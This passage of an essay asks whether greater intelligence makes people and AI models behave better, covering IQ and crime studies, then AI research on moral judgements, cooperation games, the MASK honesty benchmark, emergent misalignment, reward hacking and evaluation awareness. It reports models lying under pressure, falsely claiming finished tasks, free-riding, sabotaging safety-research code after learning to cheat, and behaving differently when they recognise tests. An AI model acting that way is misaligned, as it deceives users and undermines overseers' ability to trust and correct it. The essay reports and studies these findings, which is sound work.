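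For some years, all the evidence came from this one research team. Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us* (2019) describes a later survey by Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner, who used the same methods with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again reported behaving no better on most issues. The exception was eating meat, which they condemned more strongly and did less.

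An experiment can test more directly whether moral argument changes behaviour. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), by Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, describes one with 1,332 students. Some students read and discussed an article on the ethics of eating meat, and the rest did the same with one on charitable giving. The researchers then obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the other. So an ethics class can change what people do, at least for a while, although the researchers couldn't tell whether the students had responded to the argument or to something else about the class.

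## Whether intelligent people do less harm

Intelligent people rate their own compassion no higher than other people rate theirs, but they have far fewer criminal convictions. The best evidence on convictions comes from Sweden, Finland and Norway, where the armed forces gave most young men intelligence tests and researchers could link the scores to criminal records.

### Convictions at low, middle and high ability

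Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, studied 700,514 Swedish men born between 1961 and 1975. They compared the men's test scores at about 18 with their convictions for violent crime up to 2009, which included assault, robbery, threats, arson and homicide but not sexual offences. The scores ran from 1 to 9, with 5 as the average and each point worth about 7.5 IQ points. This equation fitted the results well:

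share of men with a conviction = Φ(a − 0.19 × score)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *a* sets the overall level. Among full brothers, 6.6% had a conviction, which makes *a* about −0.63 and gives the rates in the third column of the table. These rates are approximate and slightly too high at both ends of the scale.

| Test score | Approximate IQ | Share with a violent conviction | Share if only the link within pairs of brothers counted |
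|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 21% | 12% |
| 5 | 100 | 6% | 6% |
| 9 | 130 | 1% | 2% |

The last column uses the slope that Frisell and colleagues found when they compared full brothers who had grown up together. The slope fell from 0.19 to 0.10 in that comparison, so about half of the link remained. Part of the fall comes from chance errors in the test, which matter more in comparisons between brothers. If family had no influence, these errors should have reduced the slope only to between 0.14 and 0.17. After allowing for them, roughly 60% to 70% of the link remains.

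The slope fell less for half-brothers, to 0.13 for those who grew up together and 0.16 for those who grew up apart. So something in a shared home seems to explain part of the link, perhaps how parents treat their children. Adjusting for family income, single motherhood and town size barely changed the original slope, so the explanation is not simply money. The comparison also can't rule out genes that affect both intelligence and traits such as impulsiveness.

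Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, found a similar pattern among Finnish men born in 1987. Men in the three lowest of nine ability bands were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction by 21 as men in the three highest, according to a passage quoted by Thompson (2015) in *Dull minds and criminal acts*. Offending fell fairly steadily as scores rose, except at the ends of the scale. Men in the lowest band often offended slightly less than those just above them, and the decline levelled off or slightly reversed at the top. Stewart-Williams, in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, calls these departures modest. They may be larger elsewhere, since Mears and Cochran (2013), in *What Is the Effect of IQ On Offending*, found a curved relationship between IQ and offending in American survey data.

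*Initiation into crime* (Galloway and Pudney, 2011) examines when police in Norway first charged men with an offence. At the age when the risk of a first charge peaked, it was 6 to 17 times as high in the lowest ability group as in the highest, depending on the crime. The gap was widest for theft and violence and narrowest for alcohol and drug offences. Adjusting for parents' schooling, jobs and divorces reduced the gap only slightly.

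### Offenders who escape conviction

Official records leave out people who got away with their crimes. Frisell and colleagues think that less intelligent offenders are probably easier to identify and do worse under interrogation and in court. But for this to explain the whole gap, Swedish men with the lowest scores would have to be about 20 times as likely to be convicted as equally violent men with the highest scores.

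Researchers can also ask people what delinquent acts they have committed. Galloway and Pudney describe a 1988 study by Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva, who compared young New Zealand offenders known to the police with others who admitted to just as much delinquency but were not known to the police. The two groups had similar IQs, and both scored lower than young people who were not delinquent.

The encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Crime* puts the usual correlation between IQ and criminal behaviour at about -0.20, but it can be much weaker when people report their own, mostly minor, misbehaviour. In *Assessing Patterns of Anti-Social and Risky Behaviour in the Millennium Cohort Study*, O'Connell (2023) analysed data from more than 10,000 British 17-year-olds, who reported privately on a tablet whether they had done any of 23 things. Nearly a quarter had hit or punched someone in the past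 year, and 6% had shoplifted. Cognitive ability was very weakly related to the total, and more able teenagers reported slightly more of two of the four types of behaviour. However, the list included smoking, drinking and betting, which mainly harm the person who does them, and left out anything that fewer than 1% had done.

In *Criminal Genius*, Oleson (2016) asked 465 people with an average IQ of 149 whether they had ever committed any of 72 offences, from abusing privileges at work to homicide. Contrary to the usual pattern, they reported more offending than 756 people with an average IQ of 115. For violent crimes, they reported more arrests but fewer convictions, which suggests that very clever offenders are better at avoiding punishment.

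We can't conclude much about clever people in general from this comparison, because Oleson recruited the high-IQ group from a high-IQ society, elite universities and prisons. The comparison group consisted of students and included no prisoners. He also had to estimate some IQs from education or occupation. Since the comparison group's IQ was well above average, the study can't show whether people with an IQ of 149 offend more than people with an IQ of 90.

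His figures for white-collar crime are still a reason for caution about the Nordic studies. On his trend line, the share of people who admitted to any such crime rises from about half at an IQ near 100 to almost four fifths at the highest IQs. Much of this may be trivial, since copying copyrighted material counted, but the list also included tax evasion, insider trading and manipulating accounts. The Swedish study covered only violence and the Norwegian one left out economic offences, so both omit the crimes for which intelligence is most useful.

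### Why crime might appeal less to clever people

Misbehaviour could also lower test scores, for example because truants learn less. This can't be the main reason for the link, because the low scores come before the misbehaviour. O'Connell cites a Swedish study in which IQ at the age of three predicted criminal records up to the age of 30. Frequent offenders had averaged 88 as small children and non-offenders 101.

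Galloway and Pudney show that self-interest alone could produce the link between intelligence and less crime. In their model, a teenager can steal for quick money, but this takes time away from schooling and risks a penalty and a criminal record, both of which reduce later earnings. Able teenagers gain more from schooling, so they have more to lose. They usually steal less, even though nobody in the model cares about victims or makes mistakes. But if clever thieves were also harder to catch, theft would pay better for them, and the difference in theft would shrink or even reverse.

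The model fits theft better than violence. A man who starts a fight outside a bar makes no money from it, although he may lose a good job. In Norway the link between intelligence and crime was about as steep for violence as for theft, so a shortage of well-paid honest work probably isn't the whole explanation.

Poor impulse control is a natural explanation for the fight. In O'Connell's data, hyperactivity, which included being easily distracted and not thinking before acting, correlated most strongly with misbehaviour, at 0.25. If intelligent people are better at stopping to think, they should start fewer fights. But O'Connell cites a 2018 study by Joseph Schwartz and Kevin Beaver in which less intelligent people were more likely to be arrested even after the researchers adjusted for impulsivity.

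Concern for victims probably explains very little of the link between intelligence and misbehaviour. Less agreeable teenagers misbehaved more in O'Connell's data (a correlation of -0.18), but agreeableness was almost unrelated to intelligence in the research pooled by Stanek and Ones (-0.01). If intelligence affected behaviour only through agreeableness, its correlation with misbehaviour would be the product of the two, or about 0.002. Even the doubtful correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and compassion would give only about -0.04, assuming that compassion restrains people as much as agreeableness does. Callousness may matter more among the few people who commit serious violence, and more intelligent people do score lower on the callous side of psychopathy.

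### Cheating when nobody can find out

Paulhus and Dubois (2015) concluded from a meta-analysis, *The Link between Cognitive Ability and Scholastic Cheating*, that less able students cheat more at school. The obvious reason is that they have more to gain, since a student who knows the answers gains nothing by copying them. Character matters too. In earlier research led by Delroy Paulhus, students who cheated tended to be manipulative and callous and felt entitled to good marks (PsyPost, 2010). But manipulativeness is unrelated to intelligence, so it can't explain why able students cheat less.

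To find out whether able people are more honest, researchers need a task in which everyone gains equally from cheating. Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi designed one for *Lies in Disguise* (2013). Swiss students rolled a die in private and reported the result. They received as many francs as the number they reported, but nothing for a six. The researchers couldn't tell whether a particular student had lied, but they could estimate how common lying was from the reports as a whole. About 17% of the students should have rolled a six, but only about 6% reported one. Since nobody had a reason to invent a six, this implies that roughly 39% would have reported any number truthfully.

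Bradley Ruffle and Yossef Tobol used a similar task in *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth* (2017). They asked 427 Israeli soldiers to roll a die in private, and each point a soldier reported let him leave the base half an hour earlier on Thursday. An honest group should average 3.5. Soldiers with higher scores on the army's entrance test gave more honest reports on average. Among 156 civilians who played for cash, more able people also reported more honestly on average.

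Good students have less need to cheat on a test, but ability doesn't help anyone roll a six, so a lesser need to cheat can't explain why the more able were more honest. They may still have wanted the reward less, since high scorers may have had more pleasant jobs on the base and the more able civilians may have had more money. Some people may also have worried that reporting a high number would look suspicious. Even so, this is better evidence than school cheating or crime records that intelligence goes with a moral motive, because a liar risked no punishment. But the motive was honesty rather than kindness, since leaving early hurt nobody in particular.

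### How often people do harm and how much they do

A group that does harm less often can still do more harm in total. By the Swedish estimates, men of average ability were about six times as likely to have a violent conviction as men with the highest scores. If each offender in the top group did more than six times as much damage as an offender of average ability, the top group would do more harm per person.

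For ordinary violence, there is no sign that more intelligent offenders do greater harm. Swedish men with a conviction for homicide had an average test score of 3.6, slightly below the 3.8 for men with any violent conviction. Killing someone in a fight takes no special ability. Fraud is different, because a swindler who can write a convincing pension prospectus may empty hundreds of accounts. The greatest harm usually requires many people's cooperation, so it depends on reaching a position of power and being able to run an organisation.

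Gustave Gilbert, an American army psychologist at the Nuremberg prison, gave a German version of the Wechsler-Bellevue intelligence test to 21 of the leading Nazis on trial there and published the scores in *Nuremberg Diary* (1947). The scores averaged 128, well above the general population's average of 100. They ranged from 106 for Julius Streicher, who published a violently antisemitic newspaper, to 143 for the banker Hjalmar Schacht. Hermann Göring scored 138, and Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the occupied Netherlands while the Germans deported most of the country's Jews, scored 141.

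The scores need careful reading because Gilbert had adapted an American test, and because an IQ compares each man with others his own age, so the older defendants needed fewer correct answers for the same score. The tribunal also acquitted three of the 21, including Schacht, the highest scorer. The other 18 still averaged about 127, a score that fewer than one person in 20 reaches, and Göring and Seyss-Inquart scored too high for any plausible error in the test to mean they were unintelligent.

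A handful of such men is enough to show that highly intelligent people can commit atrocities. Anyone who believes that a sufficiently clever person could not take part in mass murder has to account for them, perhaps by arguing that the necessary level of intelligence is above an IQ of 141.

These scores can't show how often clever people commit atrocities, or whether they do so more often than others. Germany had nearly 70 million people before the war, so about 2.5 million would have scored 127 or more, but Gilbert tested only 21 men, whom the Allies had chosen for what they had done. The high scores also don't show that the Nazi movement attracted clever people. Running a ministry or a navy takes ability under any government, and the ministers and admirals of other countries might well have scored as high. To learn whether intelligence makes leaders more or less likely to commit atrocities,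 a researcher would need scores for leaders who had the same opportunity and refused.

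## Whether more capable AI models behave better

Every finding about IQ and kindness comes from people, who differ in ability but have much else in common. Their ancestors lived in groups and looked after helpless children for years. Most people also grow up with adults who praise sharing and punish theft. Research on humans can therefore show how greater ability affects beings that already have social motives, but not how it affects those without them.

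In a toy model, the good that an agent does for others equals c × a, where a is its ability and c is how much it cares about them. Most people have a positive c, so more able people tend to do more good. If a machine has a c of zero, extra ability adds no good, and if its c is negative, extra ability makes it more harmful. A researcher who studied only humans would find that good deeds increase with ability and could easily credit ability alone.

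Human data also stop far below the level of intelligence at issue. The equation fitted to the convictions of Swedish men implies that only about one in 50,000 men with an IQ of 200 would have a conviction for violence. But the Swedish test scores went up to only about 130, and in Finland offending stopped falling or rose slightly at the highest scores. The equation is therefore no guide to how a person with an IQ of 200 would behave, let alone a machine more intelligent than any human.

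Tests on AI models avoid both problems, at least up to the models' current level of ability. Most of this research uses large language models, which learn to predict text and then go through further training to become useful assistants. Developers can change the further training while leaving the model's ability much the same, which psychologists can't do with people.

### Larger models and human moral judgements

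The best evidence for the folk belief comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 versions of language models on thousands of these dilemmas. The models ranged in size from 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to about a trillion.

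The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as the victims' age, their number and whether they were crossing legally. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much changing it alone altered the model's choices. This gave every model a profile of nine numbers, m₁ to m₉, to compare with the human averages, h₁ to h₉:

D = √((m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²)

Models with more parameters came closer to human judgements. Their distance from those judgements shrank roughly in proportion to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters, so a model with ten times as many parameters was about 21% closer. At that rate, halving the distance takes about a thousand times as many parameters. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, also came closer, though the advantage was greatest among small models.

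*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), an earlier comparison of 52 models, found a less consistent pattern. Among models with published sizes, larger ones tended to be closer to human preferences, with a correlation of -0.54 between size and distance. But some newer models were further away than their predecessors. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 had a distance of 0.8, and its successor of the same size had one of 1.6. OpenAI's GPT-4 came closest, at 0.6, while the newer GPT-4o was at 0.9 to 1.0.

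Matching the average person is a doubtful measure of morality. People in the original experiment preferred to spare the young over the old (an effect of 0.5), high-status people over low-status ones (0.3), the fit over the fat (0.2) and women over men (0.1). A model that ignored these four factors but otherwise agreed with people exactly would have a distance of √(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.62, which is no better than GPT-4's. Yet Germany's ethics code for automated driving, which bin Ahmad and Takemoto discuss, calls for equal treatment regardless of such characteristics.

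The results also concern moral competence, not moral motivation, so the pension swindler could do well on the same test. A model has to learn what humans approve of to predict human writing well, and a larger model predicts that writing better.

The study also cannot isolate the effect of size. Takemoto favoured models trained to follow instructions, because those trained only to predict text often gave unreliable answers. Release date made no difference once the analysis allowed for size, which counts against the idea that newer alignment methods produced the trend. But 95% of the models came out in 2024 and 2025, so there was little time for such methods to change.

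### Models in cooperation games

Games test what a model does rather than which outcome it approves of. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same four companies. In its public goods game, each model in a group of four gave either all or none of its points to a shared fund. The experimenters doubled the fund and split it equally, so each point given returned only half a point to the giver. Each game lasted one round, and each model played each game 100 times.

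| Ordinary model, then reasoning model | Cooperated in public goods game | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Average share given in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, then o1 | 96%, then 20% | 95%, then 16% | 50%, then 42% |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, then Flash Thinking | 100%, then 2% | 96%, then 3% | 47%, then 30% |
| DeepSeek's V3, then R1 | 23%, then 0% | 3%, then 0% | 49%, then 28% |
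| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the same model with extended thinking | 99%, then 93% | 100%, then 96% | 41%, then 32% |

The reasoning model was less generous in all twelve comparisons. The Claude rows are the most informative, because they compare the same model with extended thinking off and on. Turning it on hardly reduced cooperation, but gifts in the dictator game shrank by about a fifth. GPT-4o and o1 differ in their training as well as in how long they think. OpenAI trained o1 largely by rewarding correct solutions to problems, so o1 may treat a game as a problem to solve and give the textbook answer, which in a public goods game played once is to contribute nothing.

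Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o itself reason in steps. With 15 steps, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. In one trial with five steps, the last step the model wrote for itself was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", so the extra reasoning introduced a selfish aim that was not in the rules.

Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions. The partners cooperated less as the rounds went on and o1 cooperated more, but the overall cooperation rate in evenly mixed groups still ended below 50%. In Proto and colleagues' experiments with British students, by contrast, cleverer groups cooperated more when games were long. But the students knew the odds of another round, while the models were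 told only that future interactions were uncertain, so even a model that reasons well about the future may not have been able to use that skill.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven AI agents play a 15-round contribution game. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a fund, which grew by 60% before it was shared out. Agents could join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. In the human experiment that inspired the design, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Among the non-reasoning models, Llama 3.3 70B gave 18.7 and three others gave between 13.7 and 14.9. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview gave 5.4 and 9.2.

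Results for another reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, complicate the claim in the paper's title. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens on the low reasoning setting to 11.1 on medium and 12.6 on high, but the extra giving did not benefit the group. On the high setting, agents punished one another almost as much as they rewarded one another, and they ended up with 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished.

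How much a model cooperates clearly depends a good deal on the details of the set-up. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 23% of Li and Shirado's public goods games, but gave 14.3 of its 20 tokens here. No person lost anything when a model kept its points, so a model that gave little may have taken the exercise for a puzzle. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody seems to have published the same comparisons for the leading models of late 2026. The results still refute the idea that better problem-solving always makes a model more cooperative, but the cooperation rates may be badly out of date.

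### Honesty under pressure

A knowledgeable model makes fewer false statements, which can make it look more honest than it is. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy, using 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact. The researchers first ask the model about the fact neutrally, several times, to find out what it consistently takes to be true. Then they pressure it to state the opposite, for example by asking it to finish a draft that already contains the falsehood. A model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its earlier answer. A model that wrongly believes there are living mammoths in the San Diego Zoo, and keeps saying so, is inaccurate but honest.

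In the first results, from March 2025, lying rates ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for xAI's Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (-0.60). Ren and colleagues concluded that high honesty scores probably come from design decisions and fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour, rather than from ability alone.

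Part of that negative correlation may come from the scoring. The honesty score is the share of cases in which the model does not lie, so a model gets full credit for dodging the question or for having no consistent belief to contradict, as when a weak model answers differently each time. A reader commenting on *The MASK Benchmark*, a post about the paper, proposed counting only the cases in which a model either told the truth or lied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then ranks first with 63%, and Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023, ranks second with 54%, so the change doesn't simply put the most capable models on top.

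A later analysis, the LessWrong post *Smarter models lie less*, points the other way. It compared honesty scores with results on three tests of ability, using between 24 and 28 models for each. The correlations were 0.52 with ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, 0.47 with the mixed test Livebench, and 0.15 with the academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The last could easily be due to chance. The two analyses can both be right, because one measured capability by computing power and the other by test results, and they covered different models. According to the post, the amount of training from human feedback might explain the link.

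Comparing models from the same company removes some of these differences. On Scale Labs' public leaderboard for honesty, *MASK*, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95 and the larger Claude Opus 4 scores 88, both with extended thinking. Extended thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 72 to 82 but Gemini 2.0 Flash's only from 49 to 50, and o3-mini scored 50 on its low setting and 47 on its high one. GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same, 60 and 59, although o1 had been far less cooperative in the games.

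Newer honesty scores are higher, at least for Anthropic's models, but they have not kept rising. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's own tests, gives 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for the more capable Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's most capable model when the card was published in September 2026, reports a lower honesty rate for that model than for any other Claude model released since Mythos Preview.

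Anthropic attributed the fall to the model being more likely to write falsehoods when a developer's standing instructions called for them. The model wrote, for example, that the moon landing was faked and that aliens built the pyramids. Its written reasoning identified these claims as false but described the request as "low-harm". It is debatable whether this counts as lying, since novelists also knowingly write things that are untrue. MASK partly measures how readily a model follows instructions, so a model that follows them better could score as less honest for that reason alone.

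Other companies' models show no single trend either. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, which previews results for seven newer models, reports that most still fit the pattern of honesty falling as computing power rises. Two were much more honest than expected from that pattern, and were also among the most accurate. Such a sharp split among the most capable models suggests that capability itself does not determine honesty.

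### Broader tests of behaviour

Companies also test models for more than lying. In Anthropic's automated audit, other AI models run about 4,100 investigations of the tested model, checking for such things as helping with fraud, deceiving users and getting round safety controls. Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than the less capable Claude Opus 5, but better than its own predecessor, Mythos 5. It was more likely than Opus 5 to help people misuse it, but less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

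Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic found about as much misaligned behaviour in it as in Opus 4.8, a less capable model. OpenAI shelved a new model in September 2026 because it did badly in alignment tests. In these cases, greater capability did not reliably bring better behaviour.

Good results are also harder to trust when a model can tell it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) discusses audits of Anthropic's models in which investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity to find cases where it treated a scenario as a test and let that influence a real choice. They found this in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changed the models' behaviour. It could make a model behave better than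 it would in ordinary use, or make it careless because nothing seems to be at stake. Until someone measures this effect, a more capable model may score better on audits because it is better at recognising them.

### The same ability with different training

Comparing a model before and after a change in training comes close to isolating the effect of that change. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, is an early example in which training greatly changed a model's conduct but hardly affected its exam results. According to the company's technical report, the model scored 73.7% on a set of multiple-choice exams before its training from human feedback and 74.0% afterwards. An early version with little safety training gave suggestions when someone asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, while the released version refused.

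Training can also make a well-behaved model behave worse. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. In some it wrote that AI should enslave humanity, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

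The flawed code alone did not cause this. When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code but still behaved well elsewhere. Apparently, something like ill will towards the user had spread from the coding task to the model's other behaviour. A model's training text includes many characters who trick people, and training the model to act like them in one respect seems to make it act like them in others.

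Later experiments support this explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found patterns of internal activity that corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening these patterns increased misaligned answers, and fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced the same broad effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

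*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a version that could arise by accident. A model learned to cheat on programming tasks so that they registered as solved, and it then tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. As with the security class, the effect of the training depended on whether the act was presented as acceptable.

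Good conduct can spread in the same way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) worked with older Claude models that sometimes misbehaved in a test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training on similar dilemmas improved the models' test scores, but not their behaviour in separate audits. Training a model to give people good advice about their own ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the model itself faced the temptation there. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

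This result is more encouraging than the one for ethics professors, whose careers of moral reflection made little visible difference to their conduct. The two are not really comparable, though, because a professor can think about ethics without acting on it, while training adjusts the parameters that produce everything a model does. The Claude models came to behave better because of what people at Anthropic chose to teach them, not because they became cleverer. Betley and colleagues showed that other training can make a model behave worse.

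### Whether human writing supplies the missing motives

A defender of the folk belief can accept all this and still be hopeful. Humans get their social motives from evolution and upbringing, and language models may get a substitute from the human writing they learn from, which is full of people who comfort friends and keep promises. If models absorb these values, they differ from the blank machines in the philosophers' examples, and the evidence from humans might apply to them.

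The Moral Machine results give this some support, since larger models came closer to human preferences in dilemmas that developers probably never trained them on. Emergent misalignment also supports it, though uncomfortably. A few thousand examples of bad code could hardly teach a model a whole villainous outlook, so much of it must have been there already. Human writing includes the swindler's sales patter as well as the letters of the widowers' grandchildren. A model learns to produce both, and further training strongly influences which it produces by default.

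A second hope is that alignment training works better on more capable models. *Smarter models lie less* suggests this as its most optimistic reading: if honesty and harmlessness are skills like any other, smarter models should master them more fully. The two models that broke the MASK trend fit this idea, as does the 95.4% for Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4, which was larger but less honest than Sonnet 4, does not fit it, and neither does Mythos 5.1. None of these comparisons is a proper test, since a company rarely gives two models exactly the same training. A proper test would apply the same alignment training to models of several sizes and measure how far the good behaviour spread.

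Emergent misalignment research studies how training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly more broadly. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code had this effect strongly in GPT-4o and almost not at all in the smaller GPT-4o-mini, unless they asked for answers in a format that resembled code. This fits the idea that more capable models generalise more broadly from their training, although Turner and colleagues later produced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters. If the idea is right, both good and bad training will affect more capable models more, including bad training that developers give without noticing.

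## Why people reject the worry about misaligned AI

Most Americans do not reject the idea that AI could destroy humanity, but the number who do depends heavily on how the pollster words the question. In September 2026 the polling firm Public First asked 2,064 adults how great the risk was. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Another 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none, according to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The rest gave no answer.

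Other pollsters asked slightly different questions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how concerned people were that future AI could threaten human survival. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports how many of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without specifying AI.

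| Poll in 2026 | What people answered | Worried | Not worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, September | How great is the risk? | 63% (at least moderate) | 22% (small or none) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | How concerned are you? | 73% | 25% |
| The Argument, May to June | Is extinction likely? | 27% | not reported |
| YouGov, March | How concerned are you about "a technology"? | 41% | 45% |

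Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can be very concerned about it and still not call it likely, which probably explains most of the gap between 73% and 27%. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, since people may be rating how probable the disaster is or how bad it would be. The YouGov result is odder, because fewer people were concerned about "a technology" than about AI, even though the broader term also includes nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. Perhaps mentioning AI brings a particular danger to mind. The timing may matter too, because Quinnipiac's poll followed a run of warnings about rogue AI agents.

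These questions also don't separate misaligned AI from misused AI. A person who fears the end of humanity may be picturing a dictator or a terrorist using powerful AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

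When asked specifically about AI, about a quarter of Americans or fewer dismiss the danger. Many more accept it but pay it little attention. In The Argument's poll, 25% of voters thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct but did not put AI among their two most important issues. Only 6% of all voters ranked it that highly. Any explanation of why the public isn't demanding more action on AI has to account for this indifference as well as the disbelief.

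### What the public gives as reasons

The most detailed evidence on people's reasons is from 2023. That May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the organisation then asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers in their own words. It sorted the replies of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and one reply could count under several.

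| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | What one person wrote, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Changes in the environment will finish us off much sooner |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Governments using AI on their own people are the real danger |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Siri can't even take down a text message reliably |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% | AI does only what people program it to do |
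| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | We should embrace the technology instead of fearing it |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% | A machine without emotions has no reason to take over |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | These people watch too many films |

Much of the disagreement is about priorities rather than whether the risk is real. Many people objected to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A person can think that AI might kill everyone and still want governments to deal with climate change first. Respondents younger than the median age of 30 cited other priorities more often than older respondents did (43% against 28%).

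None of the themes in the study was that a clever AI would be kind, and nobody wrote this in the several dozen comments that Rethink Priorities quotes. The person who came closest thought AI "should be easy to program to act in responsible ways", but expected the good behaviour to come from the programmers rather than the machine's intelligence. Another couldn't see why an AI would want humans to be extinct. That person may have believed that clever machines are benevolent, but could equally have believed that machines don't want anything.

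Several comments imply nearly the opposite of the folk belief. One person was unworried because AI is "not intelligent enough to actually make its own decisions", and another because no computer is intelligent enough or close to being sentient. Both think AI is safe because it lacks intelligence, so a more intelligent AI should presumably worry them more.

If none of the 342 people gave kindness as a reason, the share of all such people who would give it is very probably below 1%. The number may not have been zero, since the researchers may have included a rare reason in a broader theme. But they reported a separate theme, that AI has no physical body, which only two people mentioned, so a reason that came up more than a handful of times should have appeared in the results.

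The sample is a limitation. Participants came from Prolific, which Myers and Everett also used, and those who disagreed were 34 years old on average. The answers are also more than three years old. People who wrote in 2023 that AI was too weak to worry about may have changed their minds, and other reasons, such as distrust of AI companies, may have become more common. In the Public First poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders sincerely believed their warnings that AI could kill everyone, but 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make the products look more powerful. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in those leaders. People who think the warnings are marketing have a reason to ignore them, whatever they believe about how a superintelligence would behave.

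Some people may also reject the worry because they don't know what AI systems do. In a survey of Americans by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, just under half of respondents accurately judged AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer accurately judged its ability to act to avoid being shut down. Half still thought it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm humanity if companies developed it "without proper safeguards", although that wording makes it easy to agree.

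### What AI researchers say

Researchers don't generally rule out the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median estimate was 5% and the average was 16%.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people who worked in machine learning or studied it, and about 10% replied. The 111 participants, two thirds of them academics, rated nine statements. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The shares who agreed with the doubtful statements were:

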